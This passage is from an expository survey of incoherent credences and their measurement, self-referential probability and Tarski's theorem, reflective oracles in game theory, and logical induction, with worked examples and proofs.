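Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, the sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Average Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Still, a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%.

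In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Adding a remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the forecasts less coherent, and some irrelevant details increased the sure profit about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased it, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. But when the model answered all 14 questions at once, almost all the incoherence disappeared. Much of the incoherence therefore seems to come from answering related questions separately.

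### Is it better to be less incoherent?

If nobody can be fully coherent, one might ask why it should matter how close anybody gets. Staffel's answer, in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), is that the benefits of coherence come gradually. Somebody who moves in a straight line from incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones gains accuracy and becomes less vulnerable to Dutch books at every step:

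| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss on $1 bets | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | $0.10 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | $0.05 | 0.40625 | 0.60625 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | None | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Staffel and De Bona proved that such a path exists for every incoherent set of credences, under certain conditions. The accuracy score must be continuous, strictly proper, and a sum of separate scores for each sentence. It must also be convex, so that each further step away from the truth is penalized at least as much as the one before. And the person must move towards the nearest coherent credences, as measured by the divergence that matches the score.

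Other ways of reducing incoherence don't guarantee better accuracy. Changing credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain to 0.5 in each removes the incoherence completely, but if it rains, the Brier score worsens from 0.41 to 0.50. De Bona and Staffel accept this, and describe the claim that more accuracy is better and the claim that less incoherence is better as compatible but not equivalent.

Vulnerability to Dutch books is also a poor measure of how well credences guide decisions. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek imagines a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Option F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while option G pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. G pays more on average, 4.6 compared with 3.8 for F. Somebody with coherent credences of 0.5 in each outcome will choose F. Somebody with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails is open to a Dutch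 book, but either credence leads them to choose G.

Konek repairs the argument by replacing vulnerability to Dutch books with the average quality of the decisions that a credence recommends, which also gives a strictly proper score. He proves that for a sentence and its negation, some move towards coherence improves both accuracy and decisions, provided the two scores are similar enough. But with two standard scores, the spherical for accuracy and the logarithmic for decisions, no move from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 guarantees an improvement in both.

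### Repairs that make things worse

Staffel's argument also assumes that a person can find the right direction, which depends on all of the person's credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and in each of two complicated sentences that are logically equivalent to it, and 0.5 in no rain. He notices only that his credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.1, so he lowers his credence in rain to 0.5. That pair is now coherent, but his credence in rain now differs from his credence in the two equivalent sentences. His sure loss, with each stake limited to $1, rises from $0.10 to $0.20, and his squared distance from coherence rises from 0.0075 to 0.01.

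This does not contradict the theorem, because his change was not a step towards the nearest coherent credences. The nearest by squared distance are 0.575 in rain and in each of its two equivalents, and 0.425 in no rain. He would have to recognise the equivalences to find them, and finding the nearest coherent credences is in general at least as hard as checking coherence. The theorem shows that a beneficial path always exists, but a limited reasoner may have no practical way to find it.

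Economists study a similar problem in the theory of the second best. When one condition for an ideal outcome fails, meeting more of the others can make things worse. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, considers whether this might excuse incoherent people from updating their credences by Bayes' rule, and replies that approximate coherence is attractive only if being closer to the ideal is better. But he also finds that updating can reverse which of two people is less incoherent. In his example, both have incoherent credences about a coin's bias, and the result of a single toss determines who ends up closer to coherence.

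Babic's example depends on multiplying each credence by the probability of the observed result without rescaling the total to 1. Without rescaling, even coherent credences would usually stop adding up to 1. Babic leaves out the rescaling because it would erase the kind of incoherence he wants to compare. He concludes that, for updating, it matters whether the credences can be rescaled at all, not how far their total is from 1.

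Limited reasoners may also have to choose between methods that promote coherence and methods that promote accuracy. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of judging which of two cities is larger from a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport. One method checks the clues in order of reliability and stops at the first that favours either city. Its judgments never form a cycle, in which A is judged larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, but a single misleading clue can decide the result. Waiting until one city leads by two clues is probably more accurate, but it can produce such cycles.

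An incoherent person can sometimes add a new credence without becoming more incoherent, even if he doesn't correct the ones he has. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and he gives them credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.8. He now needs a credence in the second outcome given that the first does not occur. Schervish and colleagues prove that any value between 0.375 and 0.625 leaves the gambler's best guaranteed rate of profit unchanged. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and they show that its result always falls within the safe range when the credences add up to less than 1.

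## Probabilities that describe themselves, and Tarski's theorem

People can have credences about their own credences. Someone might be 90% sure, for example, that their credence in rain is above one half. If these credences must always be exactly right, even a reasoner with unlimited time cannot be coherent. The proof adapts a theorem about truth that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Allowing an arbitrarily small error removes the contradiction, but the resulting probabilities still cannot do everything that a definition of truth would do.

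### The liar sentence

The sentence "this sentence is not true" is true if it is not true, and not true if it is. Tarski used this ancient paradox to prove that no mathematical language rich enough to describe its own sentences can define which of them are true.

Kurt Gödel had shown how to number the sentences of arithmetic, so that statements about sentences become statements about numbers. Write 'φ' for the number of the sentence φ. A definition of truth would be a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ,

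True('φ') ⇔ φ.

For any property the language can express, Gödel's method also gives a sentence that ascribes the property to itself. Let d(x) be the number of the sentence you get by putting the number x into formula number x. Let n be the number of the formula "d(x) has the property". Putting n into this formula gives the sentence "d(n) has the property", and d(n) is the number of that sentence.

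If the language could define truth, it could also define "not true". Some sentence G would then be equivalent to "'G' is not true". But by the definition of truth, G is also equivalent to "'G' is true". This is a contradiction, so no formula defines truth.

One common response is to define truth for each language only in a richer one. Another is to accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the second response leaves many useful statements undefined, not only paradoxes, and that the language cannot express which statements are undefined. It proposes giving such sentences probabilities between 0 and 1 instead.

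### Why exact self-knowledge fails

Suppose P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P, so that some sentences are about P's values. Let H be the sentence "P('H') < 0.3", which is true exactly when P assigns H a probability below 0.3.

Exact self-knowledge would mean that P gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own values and 0 to every false one. H is the statement "P('H') < 0.3". If P(H) is below 0.3, H is true, so P(H) must be 1. If P(H) is 0.3 or more, H is false, so P(H) must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P cannot have exact self-knowledge.

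In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a weaker reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.42, for example, P must give probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and to the statement that it lies between 0.4199 and 0.4201. The principle therefore rules out errors of any fixed size, so the statement that P('φ') is at least 0.43 must have probability 0. But P need not give probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is exactly 0.42.

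Under this principle, P(H) must be exactly 0.3. If it were lower, P would give probability 1 to "P('H') < 0.3", and so probability 1 to H. If it were higher, P would give probability 1 to "P('H') > 0.3", and so probability 0 to H. At 0.3 there is no contradiction, because every open interval that contains 0.3 includes values on both sides of it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, explains that for a sentence like H, P gives probability 0.3 to P('H') being slightly under 0.3 and 0.7 to it not being under 0.3. P still gives probability 1 to P('H') being between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

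### The fixed-point proof

The case of H alone shows why such a P can exist. Suppose one distribution gives H probability p, and a second gives probability 1 to every open interval that contains p. The second distribution must then give H probability 1 if p is below 0.3 and probability 0 if p is above 0.3, but it may give H any probability if p is exactly 0.3. On a graph, these permitted values form a step that runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom. The diagonal, where the two distributions agree on H, crosses the vertical part at 0.3. With exact self-knowledge, the only permitted value at 0.3 would be 0, so the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting a permitted value.

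Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the proof:

1. Take all coherent distributions that give probability 1 to the axioms of some base theory. Any mixture of two of them is another, and any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to one of them.
2. For each such distribution P, let f(P) be the set of those that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies strictly between a and b". This set contains every mixture of its members. It is never empty, because one can read the symbol in the language as P itself and give each sentence probability 1 if it is then true and 0 if it is false.
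3. Suppose distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, while Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P).
4. Kakutani's theorem now gives some P that is in f(P), which is what the reflection principle requires.

The third step needs open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b", and so does Q. This fails for closed intervals. If Pₙ(H) = 0.3 + 1/n, every Qₙ could give probability 0 to "P('H') is at most 0.3". But P(H), the limit, is exactly 0.3, so the statement is true of P.

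### Does this escape Tarski's theorem?

MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The 2013 paper was only partly right to conclude that the theorem is in some sense "an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires.

P still cannot describe itself exactly. In a reply to comments on the announcement, the authors accept that one can say "P is within 0.00001 of 70%" but not "P is exactly 70%". They consider this a modest limitation, similar to how programmers shouldn't rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

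A greater drawback is that probability 1 does not guarantee truth. Let K be the sentence "P('K') < 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reflection principle would give K probability 1, so P(K) must be 1. But then K is false, because its probability is not below 1. P therefore gives probability 1 to a false sentence, which no definition of truth could classify as true.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the same sentence to prove that every P that obeys the reflection principle puts all its probability on nonstandard models of arithmetic and none on the ordinary whole numbers. Nonstandard models satisfy the same axioms but also contain infinitely large numbers, and hence infinitely small fractions. P gives probability 1 to "P('K') is below 1", and also to "P('K') is above 0.9", "P('K') is above 0.99" and so on. If all these statements hold together, P('K')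 is less than 1 but greater than every ordinary fraction below 1, which is possible only in a nonstandard model. The proof relies on countable additivity, which implies that if each statement on an infinite list has probability 1, so does the whole list together. Without countable additivity, one can satisfy a version of the principle using ordinary numbers alone.

Another objection, from a commenter on the announcement, is that the proof chooses P from outside the language and never shows that the language can define it, so the proof may tacitly rely on a richer language, as the usual response to Tarski does openly. The proof is also nonconstructive, meaning it shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to calculate it.

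### A version that one can approximate

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later answered both objections. It defines P by a formula of ordinary arithmetic, and P satisfies the reflection principle for that formula. A program can approximate P's values as closely as one likes by repeatedly revising its estimates. As with the procedure that is eventually right about halting, there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is.

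If a formula of arithmetic defines the distribution, the base theory may prove facts about the formula that conflict with the fixed-point argument. To prevent this, the definition first searches for a proof, in the base theory, that the formula does not assign some particular finite list of probabilities. If the search finds one, the formula assigns exactly that list. The base theory would then also prove that the formula assigns the list, which would make the theory inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, the search finds nothing, and the theory cannot rule out any finite list of probabilities. The fixed-point argument then works, and the rest of the definition uses answers to halting questions to find a suitable distribution.

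However, the base theory proves almost nothing about P. It cannot even prove that the probabilities P gives to a sentence and its negation add up to 1, because this would rule out some lists. One response to the construction was that this hardly matters, since a reasoner could learn about P from observation instead of proof.

No program can calculate a coherent P to arbitrary accuracy. P gives probability 1 to everything the base theory proves and 0 to everything it refutes. A program that could calculate each value to within 1/3 would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and no algorithm can do this for arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead gives an algorithm that refines its probabilities over time. It also assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

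### The principle cannot hold inside the system too

Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". The distributions that Christiano and colleagues constructed must give R probability 0, even though R is true of them.

To prove this, let L be the sentence "P('if R, then L') < 1". Suppose R and L both hold. By the reflection principle, which is part of R, the statement "P('if R, then L') < 1" has probability 1. That statement is L, so "if R, then L" also has probability 1, which contradicts L. So R and L cannot both hold, which means "if R, then L" is true exactly when R is false, and its probability is 1 − P(R).

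If P(R) were positive, the probability of "if R, then L" would be below 1. Since P obeys the reflection principle, it would then assign probability 1 to "P('if R, then L') < 1". That sentence is L, and L implies "if R, then L", so P would assign probability 1 to "if R, then L" as well. This contradicts its probability being below 1, so P(R) is 0.

Ordinary learning cannot correct this, because conditioning on evidence never raises a probability from 0. Some distributions that obey the reflection principle give probability 1 to their own coherence, and these give probability 0 to the reflection principle itself.

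### Löb's theorem and trusting oneself

Christiano and colleagues were looking for a way around Löb's theorem, which limits how far a mathematical system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Under the theorem, a system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. A system that proved this conditional for every φ would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and so would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its proofs are reliable. Yudkowsky saw this as an obstacle for an AI system that designs a successor and needs to trust the successor's reasoning as much as its own.

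Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails when one replaces "φ is provable" with "φ has a high probability". Coherence requires P(0 = 1) to be 0, so by the reflection principle P gives probability 1 to "P('0 = 1') is below 0.1". It therefore gives probability 1 to "if P('0 = 1') is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, P would have to give probability 1 to 0 = 1. An ordinary consistent system cannot make the same argument, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

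The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if a system proves φ, it also proves that φ is provable. The small error in the reflection principle breaks this step. If P(φ) is exactly 0.9, the principle gives probability 1 only to statements such as "P('φ') is above 0.899", whose threshold is always slightly lower than the 0.9 the proof requires.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that this has a cost as well as a benefit. Some proofs that programs will cooperate with each other rely on Löb's theorem, so they do not carry over to probabilities. The post proposes a substitute. Write □φ for "P('φ') is at least c", where c is a fixed number such as 0.9. If a system proves

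□(□φ → φ) → φ,

then it proves φ. The reason is that φ implies □φ → φ, so □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which in turn implies φ. The system therefore proves □φ → φ. Whatever it proves has probability 1, so it also proves □(□φ → φ), and hence φ. The argument needs only two rules, that provable sentences have probability 1 and that a sentence is never more probable than what it provably implies. The post left open whether these rules are consistent with the other laws of probability.

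### The procrastination paradox

A reasoner that can trust its own future behaviour may trust it too much. Benja Fallenstein studied a paradox of this kind. Suppose a machine has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it looks up the probability that it will press the button on some later day, using a P that obeys the reflection principle. If this probability is below 0.9, it presses the button. Otherwise it waits.

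The machine never presses the button, because on every day P assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a later press. Suppose instead that this probability were below 0.9 on some day n. The probability of a press after day n + 1 can be no higher, so it would also be below 0.9. By the reflection principle, P would assign probability 1 to this fact, and so to the machine pressing the button on day n + 1. The probability of a press after day n would then be 1, which contradicts the assumption.

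P's probabilities are consistent here because P puts all its probability on nonstandard models, where the button can be pressed on a day whose number is infinitely large. The machine's misplaced trust therefore has the same source as the number just below 1 in the earlier example.

### The philosophers' systems

Philosophers have studied the same problem under the name "type-free probability". A type-free theory lets probability apply to every sentence, including sentences about probability, whereas a typed theory excludes those sentences or arranges them in levels. Hannes Leitgeb developed early type-free systems by adapting theories of truth. In his systems, the theorems of the background mathematics have probability 1. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) extends this to theorems about probability itself.

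Their basic system, RKf, combines this rule with the usual laws of probability for finitely many sentences. It is consistent, and its theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers. It also contains both rules that the proposed substitute for Löb's theorem needs, so those rules are consistent with the finite laws of probability.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then the statement that φ has probability 1 also has probability 1". Adding only the converse keeps the system consistent. A second system, RKσ, adds countable additivity. It is also consistent, but it is ω-inconsistent, which means that it proves that some whole number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular whole number, that the number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. Countable additivity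 therefore conflicts with the ordinary whole numbers in RKσ, as it does under the reflection principle of 2013, which is a different requirement.

Cieśliński and colleagues also use RKf to test a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who considered it uncontroversial. The principle says that, on the supposition that one's credence in φ is a, one's credence in φ should be a. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "λ has probability below 1". On the supposition that λ has probability 1, λ is false and should have probability 0, but the principle requires 1. The supposition must therefore have probability 0. But the supposition is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ has probability 1. The system has now proved the supposition and must give it probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that its probability is 0.

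Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from Hilary Greaves to show that such sentences can describe ordinary situations. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that he will do so is below 1/2, and she cannot hide her credence. Campbell-Moore generalises several theories of the liar sentence to probability, and each gives up something different:

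| Approach | Probabilities | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | One number per sentence | Exact self-knowledge, and any confidence in the reflection principle |
| RKf | One number per sentence | Countable additivity and most axioms of self-knowledge |
| Campbell-Moore, after Saul Kripke's theory of truth | An interval for each sentence | Probability 1 for some logical truths, such as "λ or not λ" |
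| Campbell-Moore, a variant of Kripke's theory | A set of probability functions | Precise credences |
| Campbell-Moore, revision theory | A sequence of probability functions that never ends | Any one function that is clearly the correct one |

For the version with intervals, *How to express selfreferential probability* proposes restating a principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, which makes it possible to keep the principle.

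Alice's case is also a problem for the arguments that credences should be coherent. The philosopher Michael Caie suggested that she should judge credences only by how accurate they would be if she adopted them. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that she will be promoted and 1 that she will not. Then she is not promoted, and her Brier score is 0.25. The best score she can get with coherent credences is 0.5, from a credence of 1/2 in each, so Caie's criterion requires her to be incoherent. She also loses money if she bets in line with her credence in the promotion, whatever it is. If it is at least 1/2, she will pay at least $0.50 for a $1 bet that is sure to lose. If it is lower, she will sell for less than $0.50 a bet that is sure to win. Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's criterion and suggests that Alice should judge the accuracy of other credences from the point of view of the ones she has. Campbell-Moore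 adds that people in cases like this should not bet in line with their credences.

### Reflective oracles

A more limited kind of self-description, covering only what programs output, has found more uses. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that no ordinary program can answer. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program stops, but it cannot do this for every program that consults it, because such a program could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

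*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given number p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the program always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

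Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the probability were above 0.3, the oracle would always return yes, and the program would never output 1. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always return no, and the program would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle returns yes 70% of the time. P splits its probability over the sentence H in the same proportions. Fallenstein and colleagues use the same method, with Kakutani's theorem and strict inequalities, to prove that such oracles exist.

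Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.5 and no for any p above 0.8, but between these values it may give either answer.

This freedom is why a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. One could try to test whether a program halts by building a second program that runs the first and then outputs 1. If the first program halts, the second is certain to output 1, and the oracle answers yes for p = 1/2. But if the first program never halts, the second outputs nothing, and the oracle may still answer yes.

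Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle it might be given. They first construct a reflective oracle that a program can approximate in the limit. The program tries lists of approximate answers to the first k questions, and checks each list by running the programs involved for k steps. It extends a list that passes to more questions, and backtracks when no extension passes. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle. Now suppose that some program could decide halting with every reflective oracle. With the oracle just constructed, it could calculate the probability of the oracle's answer to any question to within 1/3. Another program could then calculate the answer to a question about itself, without asking the oracle, and do the opposite.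 This program would involve no randomness, so the oracle could not answer at random, and its answer would be wrong.

### Players who predict one another

Reflective oracles can model players who reason about each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If both were ordinary programs that could predict each other perfectly, whichever player was about to lose would always switch. If each tried to predict by running the other's program, neither would finish.

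Fallenstein and colleagues let each player consult the oracle instead. With utilities between 0 and 1, let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of a player's two actions. One can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. The player asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and follows the answer. The answers obey the oracle's rules if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing his own strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player then chooses heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about ties.

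In a repeated game, players also have to learn what the others are doing. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose the best action given those beliefs, will approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

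In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about opponents from this class is also in the class. If the class is expanded to include tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside it. A player who reasons about a class of opponents typically needs to be more powerful than any of them.

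Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can follow with the help of a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. A player's beliefs are a weighted average over the class, which a program can also compute with the oracle. To find a best response, the program only needs the oracle to identify the action with the higher expected reward, and when two actions are equally good, either answer will do. The best response is therefore also in the class.

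In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper also worked on the new one. In a known game that repeats forever, players with suitable beliefs over this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

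If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time. He could do much better, but he may never try another strategy because he started out almost certain that any change would leave him with no reward ever again. Players can avoid this by Thompson sampling, in which they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it for a while. The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response then tends to 1. A program can approximate these strategies, but again without a known bound on the error.

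Recent work uses reflective oracles to let programs predict a world that they are part of. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them to learning among several such agents. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. No program can compute this average, so the predictor is not one of the programs it considers. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a reflective oracle could change this, because a program with access to the oracle could predict a world that contains that program. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) takes up this idea.

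The 2026 paper requires the oracle to have a single cutoff for each program and history, answering yes below it and no above it. A predictor can therefore find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range and use it as the probability of a 1. In the earlier example of a program that sometimes never finishes, the cutoff could be any number from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is 0.6, the oracle has in effect assigned 0.1 of the missing probability to 1 and 0.2 to 0. Another reflective oracle might divide that 0.3 differently, so some predictions depend on the choice of oracle.

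## Logical induction: coherence reached only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one by revising its answers forever. The same is true of coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues found a way to keep these probabilities sensible while the program is still revising them. They weakened the Dutch book test so that the probabilities fail only if a gambler with limited computing power can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

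### Why no program can be coherent

Suppose a program could compute, to any accuracy, a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, with probability 1 for the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this program could be used to build an impossible theory. The construction goes through a list of all sentences and accepts either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. The joint probability after adding the next sentence and the joint probability after adding its negation sum to the current one, so at least one of them is positive. Computing both more and more accurately will eventually identify one that is.

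The accepted sentences never contradict one another, because a contradiction has probability 0. They include every axiom, because the negation of an axiom has probability 0. A program could therefore generate a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and proves or refutes every sentence, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

Asking only for lower bounds that approach each probability does not help. Subtracting a lower bound for a sentence's negation from 1 gives an upper bound for the sentence, so the lower bounds would be enough to compute every probability.

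A program that may revise its answers forever can easily reach coherence in the limit, but the resulting probabilities can be worthless. For example, a program can accept each sentence on the list unless it conflicts with those already accepted, and revise its decisions whenever it finds a proof of a conflict. Its decision about each sentence eventually stops changing, and the final decisions form a coherent distribution. But every probability is then 0 or 1, even for sentences that the axioms leave open. Mercier and colleagues get less extreme probabilities by averaging several such distributions.

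Coherence in the limit also permits absurd probabilities at finite times. A program could assign probability 1 to both "this computation outputs 0" and "this computation outputs 1" until the computation finished, and then correct itself.

### A market in sentences

De Finetti's Dutch book test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a gambler can guarantee that anyone he bets against loses money if he knows one logical fact that the other person does not, such as a distant digit of π.

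The weakened test works like a stock market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a "deductive process" adds theorems to a growing list. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

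A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, so a tiny change in a price changes the orders only slightly.

Many sentences will never be proved or refuted, so some shares will never pay out. A trader's holdings therefore have a possible value for each way of calling sentences true or false that agrees with the published theorems and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

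Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the most the trader can be down is $4.50, on day 9. By day 100 the trader is $50 ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining possibility.

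### How the algorithm sets the prices

Prices must not be exploitable by traders whose orders depend on those same prices. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this circularity with a fixed-point argument much like the one behind the reflection principle.

Suppose first there is only one trader. Given any list of prices, an adjustment raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at $0 or $1. The trader's strategy is continuous, so the adjustment is too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the total gain over all days below $1.

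To handle every polynomial-time trader, the algorithm combines them into one fund:

1. List the traders as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let trader k join on day k, so that only finitely many are active at once.
2. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, include a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than $b.
3. Multiply that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The copies can then lose at most $2 between them.
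4. Set each day's prices so that the whole fund gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

If some trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. That copy's share of the profits would eventually exceed the most the other copies could lose, so the fund would make unlimited money. But the fund gains less than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

Like encryption, logical induction escapes an impossibility theorem by limiting the opponent and allowing a small tolerance. Encryption with short keys also depends on the unproved existence of one-way functions, but logical induction needs no such assumption. Its pricing algorithm may run for far longer than the traders it has to withstand, whereas a sender has to encrypt quickly.

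### Convergence and coherence

The other properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion, because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price, and make 20 cents each time.

This holds for any computable order in which the theorems appear. According to *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, however, someone who chooses which theorems to show can push certain other reasoners' probabilities up or down at will, if those reasoners update by conditioning on each theorem. For example, proving that A implies many other statements tends to lower the probability of A. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's reply, a starting distribution that resists this manipulation, still allows Bayesian updating,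 and converges to coherent probabilities.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent as well. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the theorem was published and make 5 cents on each. Similar trades rule out limiting prices that violate the other laws of probability.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, it always remains possible that each share is worth $1, so this trader would exploit the market.

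### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes down one theorem for each day, though the proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1. If it fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again. The researchers compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

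For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but this can be proved from the axioms only one input at a time, by running the program. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1 as n grows, although the run may not finish until much later. The prices of the three separate outputs also eventually add up to about $1, even when nobody can yet tell which output is correct.

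The same result applies to the halting problem, if a polynomial-time procedure can write down the programs:

| Programs in the sequence | Sentence about program n | Its price on day n tends to |
|---|---|---|
| All halt | It halts | $1 |
| All provably run forever | It halts | $0 |
| All run forever, even if nobody can prove it | It halts within f(n) steps, for any fixed computable f | $0 |

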